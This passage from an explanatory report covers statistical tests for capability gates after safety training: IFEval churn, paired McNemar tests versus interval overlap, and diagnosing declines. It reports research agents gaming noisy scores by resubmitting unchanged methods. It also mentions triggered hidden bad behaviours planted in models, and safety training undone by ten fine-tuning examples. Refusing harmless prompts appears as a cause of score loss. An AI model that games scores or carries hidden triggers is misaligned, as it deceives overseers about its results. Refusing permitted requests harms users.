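Suppose S is 2 points and E is 1.5. A single training run gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to about 2.1. Averaging four training runs, each tested on the original prompts, lowers it to 1.8 or less, depending on how much of the testing noise also averages out.

Singh gives an idea of how large S can be, though for compression rather than safety training. The study compressed four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with two methods, using five seeds for each. The seed determined which 128 text passages the compression program used to adjust the weights. On MMLU, the variation between seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the error from the choice of questions. Five compressed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, made by the same method, differed by up to 6.4 points. On GSM8K, the two kinds of variation were about equal. In five of the eight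 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the seed changed which method scored higher.

These figures do not carry over directly to fine-tuning, but there is no obvious reason to expect fine-tuning to vary less. How much this variation matters depends on the claim. A developer about to release a particular checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) needs to know what that checkpoint has lost, and other seeds are irrelevant. A claim that a training method lowers IFEval by 2 points, or doesn't lower it, covers every model the method might produce, and one checkpoint is only a single sample of those models.

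Chen and colleagues trained each idea from their human researchers with three seeds. Their agents had learned that scores are noisy, and some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The researchers counted this as cheating.

The ten drops in IFEval score come from ten different recipes, so together they are fairly good evidence that this kind of training tends to lower IFEval scores. They are much weaker evidence about any single recipe. The best deception method lowered the score by at least 9.5 points, but another run of it might lower it by 6 or 14 points.

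### IFEval in 2026

IFEval is now three years old, and developers train for it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) say that it saturated quickly, with models as small as 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%. They also argue that most models overfit to its 25 types of instruction. Developers commonly generate training examples for precise instruction following, and at least one technical report, for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, describes building them from IFEval's list of instruction types. A model trained this way has practised exactly what IFEval's 541 prompts test, even if it has never seen them.

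To measure the overfitting, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with a setup similar to IFEval's but 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When they released it in July 2025, leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Some of the gap between these scores and the models' IFEval scores is probably due to harder instructions rather than overfitting, since the researchers chose the instructions partly for difficulty.

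The same paper shows that a model's IFEval score can rise while its answers get worse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 with rewards for satisfying checkable instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They observed that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. If a developer mixes IFEval-style examples into safety training, the IFEval score may hold up while the model gets worse at following other kinds of instruction, which a gate that uses only IFEval would not detect.

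Saturation is less of a problem for a gate than for a leaderboard, because a gate is meant to detect declines. A starting model that scores 85% has plenty of room to decline, even if it has little room to improve. Small models have less room to decline on IFBench because their scores start low. The released Tülu 3 model, for example, scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench. For models of the size that Chen and colleagues used, IFEval is still a reasonable way to detect a decline, and IFBench is useful for checking whether a result extends to unfamiliar instructions.

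*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a small number of faulty IFEval items, including prompts with misleading typos and prompts whose instructions contradict each other. One prompt asks for the character "#" at least four times, but the original checker can count only the letters a to z. A prompt that no response can pass has little effect on a measurement of drift, because the starting model and the trained model both fail it. Repairing the checker between the two measurements distorts the result more, because the trained model could then pass prompts that the starting model could not have passed.

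IFEval's design also limits what it can measure. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of this kind still centre on English, although M-IFEval covers French, Japanese and Spanish. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFEval's instructions apply to the whole response. Its own benchmark adds instructions about content and instructions that apply to only part of a response. *LIFT* also describes MOSAIC, which has 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints each. At a score of 70%, the standard error is about 2.0 points on the full IFEval and would be about 0.7 on 4,000 prompts, so a developer who needs to measure small declines may need more prompts than IFEval has.

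## How large a decline a gate can detect

Take a gate with 200 IFEval prompts and a starting model that scores 70%. Suppose that safety training changes the results of about 40 prompts, so that churn is 20%. How far the score must fall before the gate rejects the trained model depends heavily on the rule. Four common rules give these cut-offs:

| Rule | The gate rejects the model if | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
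| Fixed threshold | The score falls by more than 2 points | 2 points |
| Non-overlap | The two models' 95% intervals do not overlap | 13.2 points |
| Unpaired test | The difference is significant at 5%, two-sided | 9.3 points |
| Paired test | Losses outnumber gains significantly at 5%, one-sided | 5.2 points |

The 20% churn is an assumption, because churn can't be measured until both models have been run. It is higher than the IFEval churn of 8.5% to 14.6% that Kübler and colleagues report in their appendix for six compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B. Moving the uncompressed model to different hardware alone produced churn of 6.3% to 6.7%. Safety training is meant to change what a model writes, so it could plausibly cause more churn than compression does.

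### Deriving the cut-offs

The fixed threshold of 2 points comes from earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who called differences of up to 2 points negligible. Kübler and colleagues use it as a baseline for their own method. The threshold needs no calculation, but it ignores the size of the test. With 200 prompts and 20% churn, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(0.20/200), or 3.2 points, from chance alone, so an undamaged model would fail about one time in four. With 25,000 items and 9% churn, the standard deviation is only 0.19 points, so a model could pass despite a loss several times larger than chance could explain.

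Changing the threshold doesn't remove this problem, because a model whose true loss equals the threshold passes about half the time, wherever the threshold is set.

**Non-overlap.** The gate rejects the trained model only if the top of its 95% interval lies below 63.6%, the bottom of the starting model's interval, so the cut-off is the score p that satisfies

p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200) = 0.636

The two intervals just meet when the trained model scores about 56.8%, a fall of 13.2 points. The starting model's interval extends 6.4 points below its score, and the trained model's extends about 6.9 points above its own. Chen and colleagues, whose gate uses this rule, put its cut-off at roughly 11 to 13 points. The lower figure fits a starting score of about 85%, where both intervals are narrower.

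**Unpaired test.** This test treats the two runs as separate samples and asks whether the difference between the scores is large compared with its own standard error:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For scores of 70% and about 61%, the standard errors are 3.2 and 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a cut-off of 9.3 points. A one-sided test, which detects only declines, multiplies by 1.645 instead, giving a cut-off of 7.8 points.

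The **paired test** uses the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Its standard error is √(churn/n), which is again 3.2 points, and 1.645 times that is 5.2 points.

Pairing accounts for most of the gap between 9.3 and 5.2 points. The rest comes from using a one-sided test, since a two-sided paired test would have a cut-off of 6.2 points. Krishnamachari recommends two-sided tests unless the analyst has a strong reason to expect one direction and commits to it before seeing the data. A capability gate meets both conditions, because its purpose is to catch declines and its designer fixes the rule in advance.

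### Why non-overlap rejects so rarely

A gate that rejects a model when the 95% intervals of the two scores don't overlap will wrongly reject an unchanged model far less than 5% of the time. This rule requires the scores to differ by more than the sum of their margins of error, as if both were off by the full margin in opposite directions. Independent errors rarely combine that way, so the unpaired test instead uses the square root of the sum of the squared margins.

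If the two standard errors are equal, non-overlap requires a difference of 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, while the unpaired test requires √2 × 1.96 = 2.77. Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, calculate that in this case the 95% intervals from two independent samples fail to overlap 0.56% of the time when there is no true difference. A gate counts only declines, which halves the rate to 0.28%, or about one unchanged model in 360.

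The rule departs most from an ordinary 5% test when the two standard errors are equal, and slowly approaches that test as one interval becomes much narrower than the other. A gate that runs both models on the same number of prompts will usually be close to this worst case.

The rule becomes even stricter when both models answer the same prompts. In the example, the noise in the difference is 3.2 points and the cut-off is 13.2, more than four times as large, so an unchanged model would fail less than once in 50,000 tries. Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, call the overlap check "exceedingly conservative" for paired data.

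Here, a "conservative" test is one that is less likely to detect a difference. In many fields that is the cautious choice, because researchers most want to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist. In a capability gate, however, it makes the gate more likely to pass a damaged model.

Ryan and Leadbetter also give a real example from a Texas survey about bicycle helmets. About 67% of pupils in grades 4 to 6 agreed that they must wear a helmet, compared with about 42% in grades 7 and 8. The two 95% intervals overlapped by 0.3 points, so someone relying on overlap would have concluded that the age groups did not differ. However, the proper test of the 25-point difference gave p = 0.0099.

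In a second calculation, they compare two groups of equal size with proportions of 65% and 40%. The difference becomes significant at 30 people per group, but the intervals overlap until each group has more than 57. The rule therefore needs nearly twice as much data, because its cut-off is √2 times too large and making up for that takes twice the sample.

Narrower intervals would bring the error rate back to 5%. Maghsoodloo and Huang find that the right confidence level for two independent samples with equal standard errors is 83.4%. *Contrasting Diversity Values* arrives at 84% using simulated data. With 83.4% intervals, the cut-off in the IFEval example drops from 13.2 points to 9.3, the same as for the unpaired test. Matching the paired test would require intervals of about 57%, and that level would change with the churn, so it is simpler to run the paired test.

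Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, show that whenever the overlap method finds a difference, the standard test finds one too. A rejection from the overlap check is therefore trustworthy, but the check can pass a model that the standard test would reject. They advise against the method for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better one. Somebody reading a published chart of scores and intervals may well lack that information, but the person running the gate has it, because the evaluator has already marked every prompt for both models.

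### The paired test, step by step

To run a paired test, the evaluator sorts the prompts by whether each model got them right. Suppose the trained model in the example gets 128 prompts right, 12 fewer than the starting model:

| | Starting model right | Starting model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained model right** | 114 | 14 (c) | 128 |
| **Trained model wrong** | 26 (b) | 46 | 72 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

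Here b is the number of losses (prompts that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards), and c is the number of gains (the reverse). With b = 26, c = 14 and n = 200 prompts, the score has fallen by (b − c)/n, or 6 points, and churn is (b + c)/n, or 20%.

The other 160 prompts don't help determine whether the model got worse, because b − c would be the same whether both models passed all of them or both failed all of them. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed this out in 1947, and the usual test for such a table is named after him.

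If training had no overall effect on accuracy, each changed prompt would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The 40 changes would then behave like 40 tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the chance of getting at least 26 heads:

p = [C(40, 26) + C(40, 27) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ = 0.040

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 40 changes. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test that Kübler and colleagues propose for detecting damage to a model. It takes one line with a standard function for binomial tests, such as `binomtest` in the Python library SciPy, and the only inputs are b and b + c.

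The gate rejects this model at the 5% level. The unpaired test on the same two scores gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.20, and the two 95% intervals overlap across more than half their width.

One fewer loss and one more gain would have changed the decision, because 25 losses and 15 gains, a fall of 5 points, give a p-value of 0.077. When exactly 40 results change, the exact test therefore requires a fall of 6 points. This is slightly more than the 5.2 points from the approximate formula because prompts come in whole numbers. In the earlier example, where the score fell from 140 to 134, 40 changes would mean 23 losses and 17 gains. The p-value is then 0.21, so the fall is still not statistically significant with pairing. Pairing does narrow the 95% interval for the change, from [−12, +6] points to [−9, +3] points.

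The exact test is a little conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With 26 losses and 15 gains, the exact p-value is 0.059 and the mid-p value is 0.044, so the decline is significant at the 5% level only under the mid-p version. Either version is reasonable if the designer chooses it before seeing the results. Neither helps much when very few results change. The exact test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than five changes, even if all are losses.

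### Where √(churn/n) comes from

Give each prompt a value of 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change. The average of these values is the fall in the score. Squaring them turns both kinds of change into 1, so the average of the squares is the churn. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which for a true decline D gives

variance of the measured fall = (churn − D²)/n

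If the true decline is zero, this simplifies to churn/n, and its square root is the standard error that the paired test uses.

The unpaired test usually overstates the standard error because it amounts to assuming a churn of 42%. If two models both score 70% and their results are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% of prompts, and putting 42% into the formula gives the unpaired test's standard error of 4.6 points. Real churn is usually much lower, because a prompt that is hard for a model before fine-tuning tends to stay hard afterwards.

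Kübler and colleagues consider a typical compressed model, with an accuracy of about 50% and churn of about 10%. For that model, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large, compared with about 1.4 times in the IFEval example.

### The chance that a real decline passes

A cut-off describes the observed fall, but the person relying on a gate cares about the true one. A model that has truly lost 10 points will show a fall of 7 in some tests and 13 in others. If k is the rule's cut-off, the chance that a true loss of D passes is approximately

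Φ((k − D)/√((churn − D²)/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For the 10-point loss, the standard deviation in the denominator is √(0.19/200), or 3.1 points. The non-overlap cut-off lies 3.2 points above the true loss, just over one standard deviation, so the model passes about 85% of the time. The paired cut-off lies 4.8 points below the true loss, and the model passes about 6% of the time.

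| True loss | Fixed 2-point threshold | Non-overlap | Unpaired test | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 5 points | 19% | Over 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 10 points | Under 1% | 85% | 40% | 6% |
| 15 points | Under 1% | 28% | 3% | Under 1% |

These figures are the chances that a model passes the gate, with 200 prompts and 20% churn. The exact version of the paired test passes slightly more damaged models, roughly 58% of all those with a 5-point loss and 7% of all those with a 10-point loss.

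The fixed threshold detects damage most often here, but only because it also rejects about a quarter of the undamaged models. A paired test that rejected 24% of undamaged models would detect damage just as often. With a paired test, though, the designer can choose that error rate and keep it the same when the number of prompts changes.

No rule reliably detects a 5-point loss with 200 prompts, and the paired test misses it about half the time. The non-overlap rule misses more than a quarter of 15-point losses, and it catches four in five damaged models only once the true loss reaches nearly 16 points. Its 13-point cut-off therefore makes the gate seem more sensitive than it is.

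The paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 2.49 × √(churn/n). The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, for the 5% error rate, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

| Churn | 200 prompts | 541 prompts (full IFEval) | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 points | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 7.9 points | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
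| 30% | 9.6 points | 5.9 points | 3.0 points |

More churn makes a loss of a given size harder to detect, because the additional gains and losses cancel out and add only noise. Kübler and colleagues therefore say there is no general answer to how many items it takes to detect, say, a 0.2-point drop. A designer can measure churn on a few early candidates and plan for a somewhat higher figure.

Even when a published result lacks item-by-item counts, a reader can calculate a worst case. The smallest of the five large falls that the Anthropic gate passed was 9.5 points on 200 prompts. That fall would give a one-sided paired p-value below 0.03 even if churn were as high as 42%.

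### Small losses in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the paired test on compressed language models. They did not give the models safety training, but compression raises the same question of whether the new version is worse than the old one. They used the same six benchmarks as the reruns described earlier, leaving out the mathematics benchmark for the largest model, and pooled the losses and gains.

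Their clearest example is a version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct that keeps its original weights but uses 8-bit numbers for attention (the step in which the model relates words to one another) and for the stored results of that step. On 25,282 items, there were 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the paired test gave p = 0.000017. The model would have passed the 2-point rule. It would also have passed a two-sided unpaired test, because that test's standard error is about 0.44 points, compared with 0.19 for the paired test.

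The decline appeared on the three largest benchmarks, mainly in mathematics and MMLU-Pro. On IFEval, 23 losses and 23 gains left the score unchanged, and the score on a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles rose slightly.

Another compressed version of the same model had almost the same churn, 8.7% compared with 9.0% for the damaged version, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains nearly cancelled. A rule that rejects models with churn above 5%, which Kübler and colleagues also used as a baseline, would have rejected both. The direction of the changes distinguishes the damaged version from the other one. The four reruns of the uncompressed model passed the paired test with p-values of at least 0.56.

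As an example of how small a loss the test can detect, the paper cites a drop of 0.29 points on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, with 453 losses and 395 gains on 20,282 items (p = 0.025). Its abstract says that the tests can confidently attribute drops of about this size to real damage, which seems too strong for this case. One of the paper's three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p = 0.076, and a model counts as degraded if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05. By that rule, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that lost only 0.11 points also counts as degraded, although pooling all its losses and gains gave p = 0.21. A different compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model is better evidence that the test can detect small losses. Its accuracy fell by 0.61 points, also far below the 2-point threshold, with p = 0.000013.

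These results required more than 20,000 items, and IFEval has 541. An example in Kübler and colleagues' appendix shows that pairing can help detect a decline on IFEval even at that size. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights scored 71.0%, compared with 74.9% for the original. It failed 50 items that the original passed and passed 29 that the original failed. The exact paired test gives p of about 0.01, while the two-sided unpaired test gives 0.15 and the 95% intervals overlap.

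The same arithmetic applies to a safety-tuned model, since the test uses only the counts of losses and gains. But the size of the decline it can detect may differ. If churn on the large suite were 20% instead of 9%, the decline that the test detects 80% of the time would rise from about 0.5 points to 0.7.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing items whose results are unlikely to change, because items on which both models agree add nothing to the test. I would be more hesitant to copy this suggestion, although dropping the MMLU-Pro questions whose result never changed in the ten runs described earlier removed almost half the benchmark while keeping 86% to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused.

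Compression disturbs a model slightly everywhere, so it mostly changes results that were already uncertain. Safety training can change behavior more abruptly, for example by teaching a model to refuse a type of request it had always handled correctly. The trimmed benchmark would no longer contain such items. Anyone trimming a benchmark for a safety gate should probably keep at least a random sample of the items that the starting model always gets right.

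### Detecting a loss and deciding whether it matters

With enough test items, a gate that rejects every detectable decline will reject a model for a loss that no user would notice. It would also reject a model that lost 0.3 points but became much harder to jailbreak, a trade that a developer could reasonably accept. Krishnamachari points out that any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant with enough data, and advises researchers to report the size of an effect first and the p-value last.

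The objection is correct about gates that decide on significance alone. But it doesn't justify a weaker test, because the cut-off in such a test depends on the number of prompts, not on a judgement about which losses are small enough to accept. Under non-overlap, the cut-off for a starting score of 70% is about 13 points with 200 prompts, 8 points with the full IFEval and 4 points with 2,000 prompts. A developer who defends the 13-point cut-off as a tolerance for trivial losses would have to explain why a 10-point loss is trivial on a sample of IFEval but serious on the full benchmark.

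It is better to measure the decline as precisely as the budget allows and then decide separately how much decline is acceptable. Kübler and colleagues report the size of each drop and its standard error alongside the p-values, and separately note that a compressed model may still be worth using despite some loss. The acceptable decline, called the margin, depends on what people will use the model for, and a significance test cannot determine it.

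Keeping the steps separate also helps prevent reading too much into a rejection. The model with 26 losses and 14 gains failed the paired test, but the two-sided 95% interval for its decline runs from about zero to 12 points. That is enough evidence of some loss to justify a closer look, but very poor evidence of its size. If the developer would accept a decline of 3 points but not 8, the next step is to run both models on the remaining 341 IFEval prompts. With the same churn, the interval would then extend about 3.8 points either side of the measured decline, instead of about 6.1.

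## Finding out what a decline in IFEval means

A model's IFEval score may fall by 10 points because the model has lost some of its ability to follow instructions. The score may also fall because the model now opens its answers with a warning or refuses a few harmless requests, since the checker fails many of those responses too. These problems hurt users in different ways and need different fixes, so a developer who finds a decline should look for its cause before deciding what to do.

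Chen and colleagues report their ten IFEval declines in an appendix, without breaking them down by cause or type of instruction. Their gate used only the prompt-level strict score, which almost any kind of fault can lower, so a decline gives little indication of which fault occurred.

### Five possible causes

| Cause | Effect on the response | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Added warnings or opening lines | Extra text breaks a required format | The strict score falls further than the loose score |
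| Refusals of harmless prompts | Required content is missing | Minimum lengths and keywords fail, while maximum lengths still pass |
| Longer, shorter or cut-off answers | The response misses a length limit or loses its ending | Length and closing-phrase instructions fail, and more responses may reach the token limit |
| Disregard of text added to a request | The model answers the request and ignores the format | Many types of instruction fail, in responses that otherwise read well |
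| Lost ability to combine instructions | The model follows some instructions and drops others | Prompts with two or three instructions fall much further than prompts with one |

A model trained to be careful about facts may start adding a warning such as "I can't confirm this from the source." A warning on its own line at the top or bottom of the answer usually lowers only the strict score, but one that is in the middle or takes up two lines can make the answer fail under both strict and loose scoring. The difference between the strict and loose declines is therefore only a rough count of the failures these warnings cause.

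Refusals are an obvious possible cause of the IFEval decline in the jailbreak run. The agents' methods against jailbreaks combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests, but the acceptance rule for the ten main runs didn't include this check.

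The agent that developed the best deception method foresaw that training a model to disregard part of its prompt could do more general damage. This could lower IFEval scores, because IFEval's format instructions are also text added to ordinary requests. The large IFEval drops in the prompt-injection and deception runs fit this explanation. The sycophancy run fits it less well, because it taught a model to set aside the user's stated belief, which is also added text, yet it is not among the five runs with large drops. But that run closed only 26% of its safety gap, so the training may have changed the model less.

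A lost ability to combine instructions is harder to establish, because pass rates on prompts with several instructions fall further even when that ability is intact. If failures are independent, a drop from 90% to 87% on one-instruction prompts would lower the pass rate on three-instruction prompts from about 73% to 66%. Only a much larger drop, say to 50%, would suggest a separate problem with combining instructions. The Anthropic sample is too small to test this well. With 302 instructions across 200 prompts, it can contain at most 51 prompts with three instructions, and a pass rate on 51 prompts has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

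### The checks in order

The cheapest checks come first. The first four need only the saved responses from both models.

1. Compare the strict decline with the loose decline.
2. Compare the two models' pass rates on each type of instruction, and look for increases as well as decreases. If minimum lengths fail more often and maximum lengths less often, the answers have become shorter.
3. Count refusals, typical response length, and responses that reach the token limit. Use all the prompts, including those that both models passed, because a change in length may be widespread without yet breaking many limits.
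4. Read every response that changed from right to wrong, and every one that changed from wrong to right. The reader should not know which model wrote which response.
5. Run both models again with a reminder in the prompt to follow every format instruction.
6. Retrain the trained model briefly on the starting model's own answers to ordinary requests, and test it again.

Some losses would have happened without any training, because some results change from run to run. The gains in step 4 show roughly how many, but people tend to skip them because only the losses look like damage. Rerunning the unchanged starting model gives examples of these accidental losses.

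The reminder in step 5 should go at the beginning of the request, because if the model has learned to disregard text at the end, it may disregard a reminder there too. The starting model needs the same reminder, because the reminder may improve its score too.

### A 10-point fall, taken apart

Suppose a starting model gets 140 of 200 prompts right and the trained model gets 120. Behind the 10-point fall are 30 losses and 10 gains. (The figures in this example are invented.)

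Under loose scoring, the starting model gets 144 right and the trained model 132, a fall of 6 points. So about 4 of the 10 points come from text that loose scoring removes. Reading the 40 changed prompts gives a fuller account:

| Cause | Losses | Gains | Net fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line or closing warning | 9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Refusal of a harmless prompt | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong length or cut-off answer | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
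| Format instruction ignored | 7 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Near miss with no clear pattern | 5 | 6 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **30** | **10** | **10.0** |

Each gain is listed under the fault that the starting model made and the trained model avoided. The last row looks like ordinary churn, because its losses and gains nearly cancel. Anyone reading only the losses would have blamed training for those five losses too.

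The smaller rows are uncertain. If training had no effect on refusals, all four changed results would still be losses one time in 16, so this is not strong evidence. For opening lines, nine or more losses out of ten would happen by chance about 1% of the time, but that figure is somewhat too low if the reader chose the categories after seeing the responses.

Now suppose a reminder at the start of the prompt raises the trained model from 60% to 66% and the starting model from 70% to 71%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, and the trained model now follows six of the seven format instructions it had ignored. It can evidently still follow these instructions but no longer does so reliably without the reminder.

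Each row has a different fix. Adding training examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones may reduce the refusals, and a higher token limit may let the cut-off answers finish. For ignored instructions, the obvious fix is to include format instructions in the safety training. One agent did this in the deception run, but the IFEval score still fell.

The first row matters for more than presentation, because a warning sentence before the JSON can make the whole reply unusable to a program that expects only JSON. A person reading the same reply in a chat window would hardly notice.

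### Suppressed ability and lost ability

A model can score badly on a skill that it could still use after a small intervention. Two LessWrong posts describe this in detail for off-model supervised fine-tuning, which trains one model on another model's answers. The researchers think it could remove hidden bad behaviour, but it often made the trained model worse at mathematics.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* trained several models on other models' answers to generic chat requests. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems often fell sharply, even when the answers came from a stronger model. Training the weakened models on answers they had given to generic chat requests before the decline usually restored most of the lost performance quickly. So few examples of chat answers are unlikely to have taught the models competition mathematics, which suggests the ability was probably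 still there.

The researchers think the training pushed each model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Two further experiments support this. In the first, starting a weakened model's response with a few words from the original model raised its score faster than the same words did for Llama models. In the second, half the training examples carried the label "mode A" and half "mode B", and performance dropped only in mode B. General damage to the weights should have lowered performance in both modes.

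Giving a weakened model up to 64 attempts at each problem narrowed the gap between it and the original model but did not close it. Reinforcement learning recovered the lost ability only in some cases. After training that changed all the weights, the Qwen models recovered fully, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly.

A companion post from June 2026, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, tests the remedy on 15 hidden bad behaviours, each activated by a trigger and planted in a model one at a time. The researchers used off-model training to remove each behaviour, then gave the model "reminder training" on answers generated before the removal. The mathematics score often recovered without much return of the bad behaviour, and the results were best after only 320 examples.

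These posts explain the Anthropic declines only indirectly, because their pattern is almost the reverse. In the first post, IFEval scores mostly held up while mathematics scores fell, although with 200 problems per benchmark, an IFEval decline of several points could easily go unnoticed. Most of Chen and colleagues' methods also trained a model on its own outputs, and their rules forbade copying from a stronger model.

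A smaller experiment in the first post comes closer. The researchers asked each model to talk like a pirate, trained it on the resulting answers, and tested it without the pirate request. This caused little or no loss except on IFEval, where the pirate style itself lowers the score. A change of style in a model's own outputs can therefore lower IFEval scores with little or no loss in mathematics and knowledge, roughly as in most of the Anthropic runs. Establishing whether the same thing happened there would require the saved responses.

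Experiments on memory for facts are cleaner because the researchers know exactly what a model has learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

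To find out what the model had retained, they retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts about the second half, this retraining could not have restored them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the new training. Zheng and colleagues call such a loss "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

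Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen. They also used fictional people, split into two groups, each with its own list of hometowns and employers. They then trained the model on new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined.

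The early collapse happened because training shifted the model's internal representations of all the stored facts in the same direction, towards the second list. The model then favoured answers from that list over answers from the first, although it could still tell the old facts apart. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared, but the slow decline remained because it came from changes to individual facts. Both kinds of forgetting lower accuracy, so an accuracy score alone cannot distinguish them.

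Nobody has shown that instruction following behaves the same way. Facts are separate items, so a researcher can retrain a model on half of them and test it on the other half, whereas following a word limit is closer to a habit. These studies make suppression a serious possible explanation for a decline in IFEval, but it has to be tested in each case.

### What recovery proves

Recovery after brief retraining shows that an ability was still easy to elicit, provided the retraining could not have taught it. For IFEval, the retraining data should therefore exclude examples with checkable format instructions, which can raise the score even of a model that had lost no ability. The starting model's answers to ordinary requests are better retraining data. Even then, the starting model should get the same retraining as a control, because training a model on its own outputs can also shift its IFEval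 score.

A failure to recover is weaker evidence, because an ability that resists one method of recovery may respond to another. Palit and colleagues repeated their experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, using facts it could already recall. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned details, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered, however long they continued. But removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix brought most of the old facts back, while removing a random direction had no effect.

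Retraining can also undo the safety training. Zheng and colleagues report that only ten training examples giving a Llama 2 chat model a new, fully obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and that ten examples of refusals raised it again to about 99%. A developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests after any retraining that restores the IFEval score. The reminder-training result is encouraging here, but the researchers warn that a model's own outputs could carry unwanted behaviour back into it, and they did not test against an adversary who had tampered with those outputs.

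The measured decline still affects users, who get the model as it is, so a gate should score the checkpoint the developer intends to release. If a retrained version keeps its safety gains and recovers its IFEval score, the developer can release that version instead, once it has also passed the gate.

### When the score stays the same

A model's behaviour can also change without its score changing. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this in compressed models by churn, which they call "flips". Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of results flipped.

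The close match between gains and losses seems odd, because any change to a right answer on a four-option question makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. But Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers. On MMLU, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often. One 4-bit compression method changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

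Using published results, Singh found the same cancellation across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Median churn was 12.0%, more than five times the median net change of 2.2 points. Within a single comparison, the typical ratio of churn to net change was lower, at 3.85, excluding comparisons with no net change. Newer compression methods caused about a third as much churn as older ones, but the ratio of median churn to median net change was nearly the same.

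In 145 of these comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test on one MMLU subject, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. About a third of the results changed, but the score stayed the same. Such an exact balance is more likely to occur by chance on a short test, and this was an older and rougher form of compression.

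Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when an unchanged model is rerun, and that counting flips doesn't test whether the count is large. On IFEval, changing only the hardware caused about three-quarters as many flips as they found in the compressed model whose 23 losses and 23 gains cancelled out, so a flip count is informative only when compared with the count from a rerun of the starting model.

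Despite this objection, flips can still reveal changes that accuracy misses. When Dutta and colleagues tested compressed models in two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals even though their benchmark accuracy was similar.

For a safety-tuned model, which results changed matters more than how many, and high churn is not in itself a fault. If 15 losses are all refusals and 15 gains are all answers that now respect a word limit, the IFEval score is steady, but users have lost 15 answers, and shorter answers to other prompts don't make up for that. It is therefore worth breaking down the changes by cause on a final model, even when it has passed the gate with no decline.

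### Abilities outside the gate

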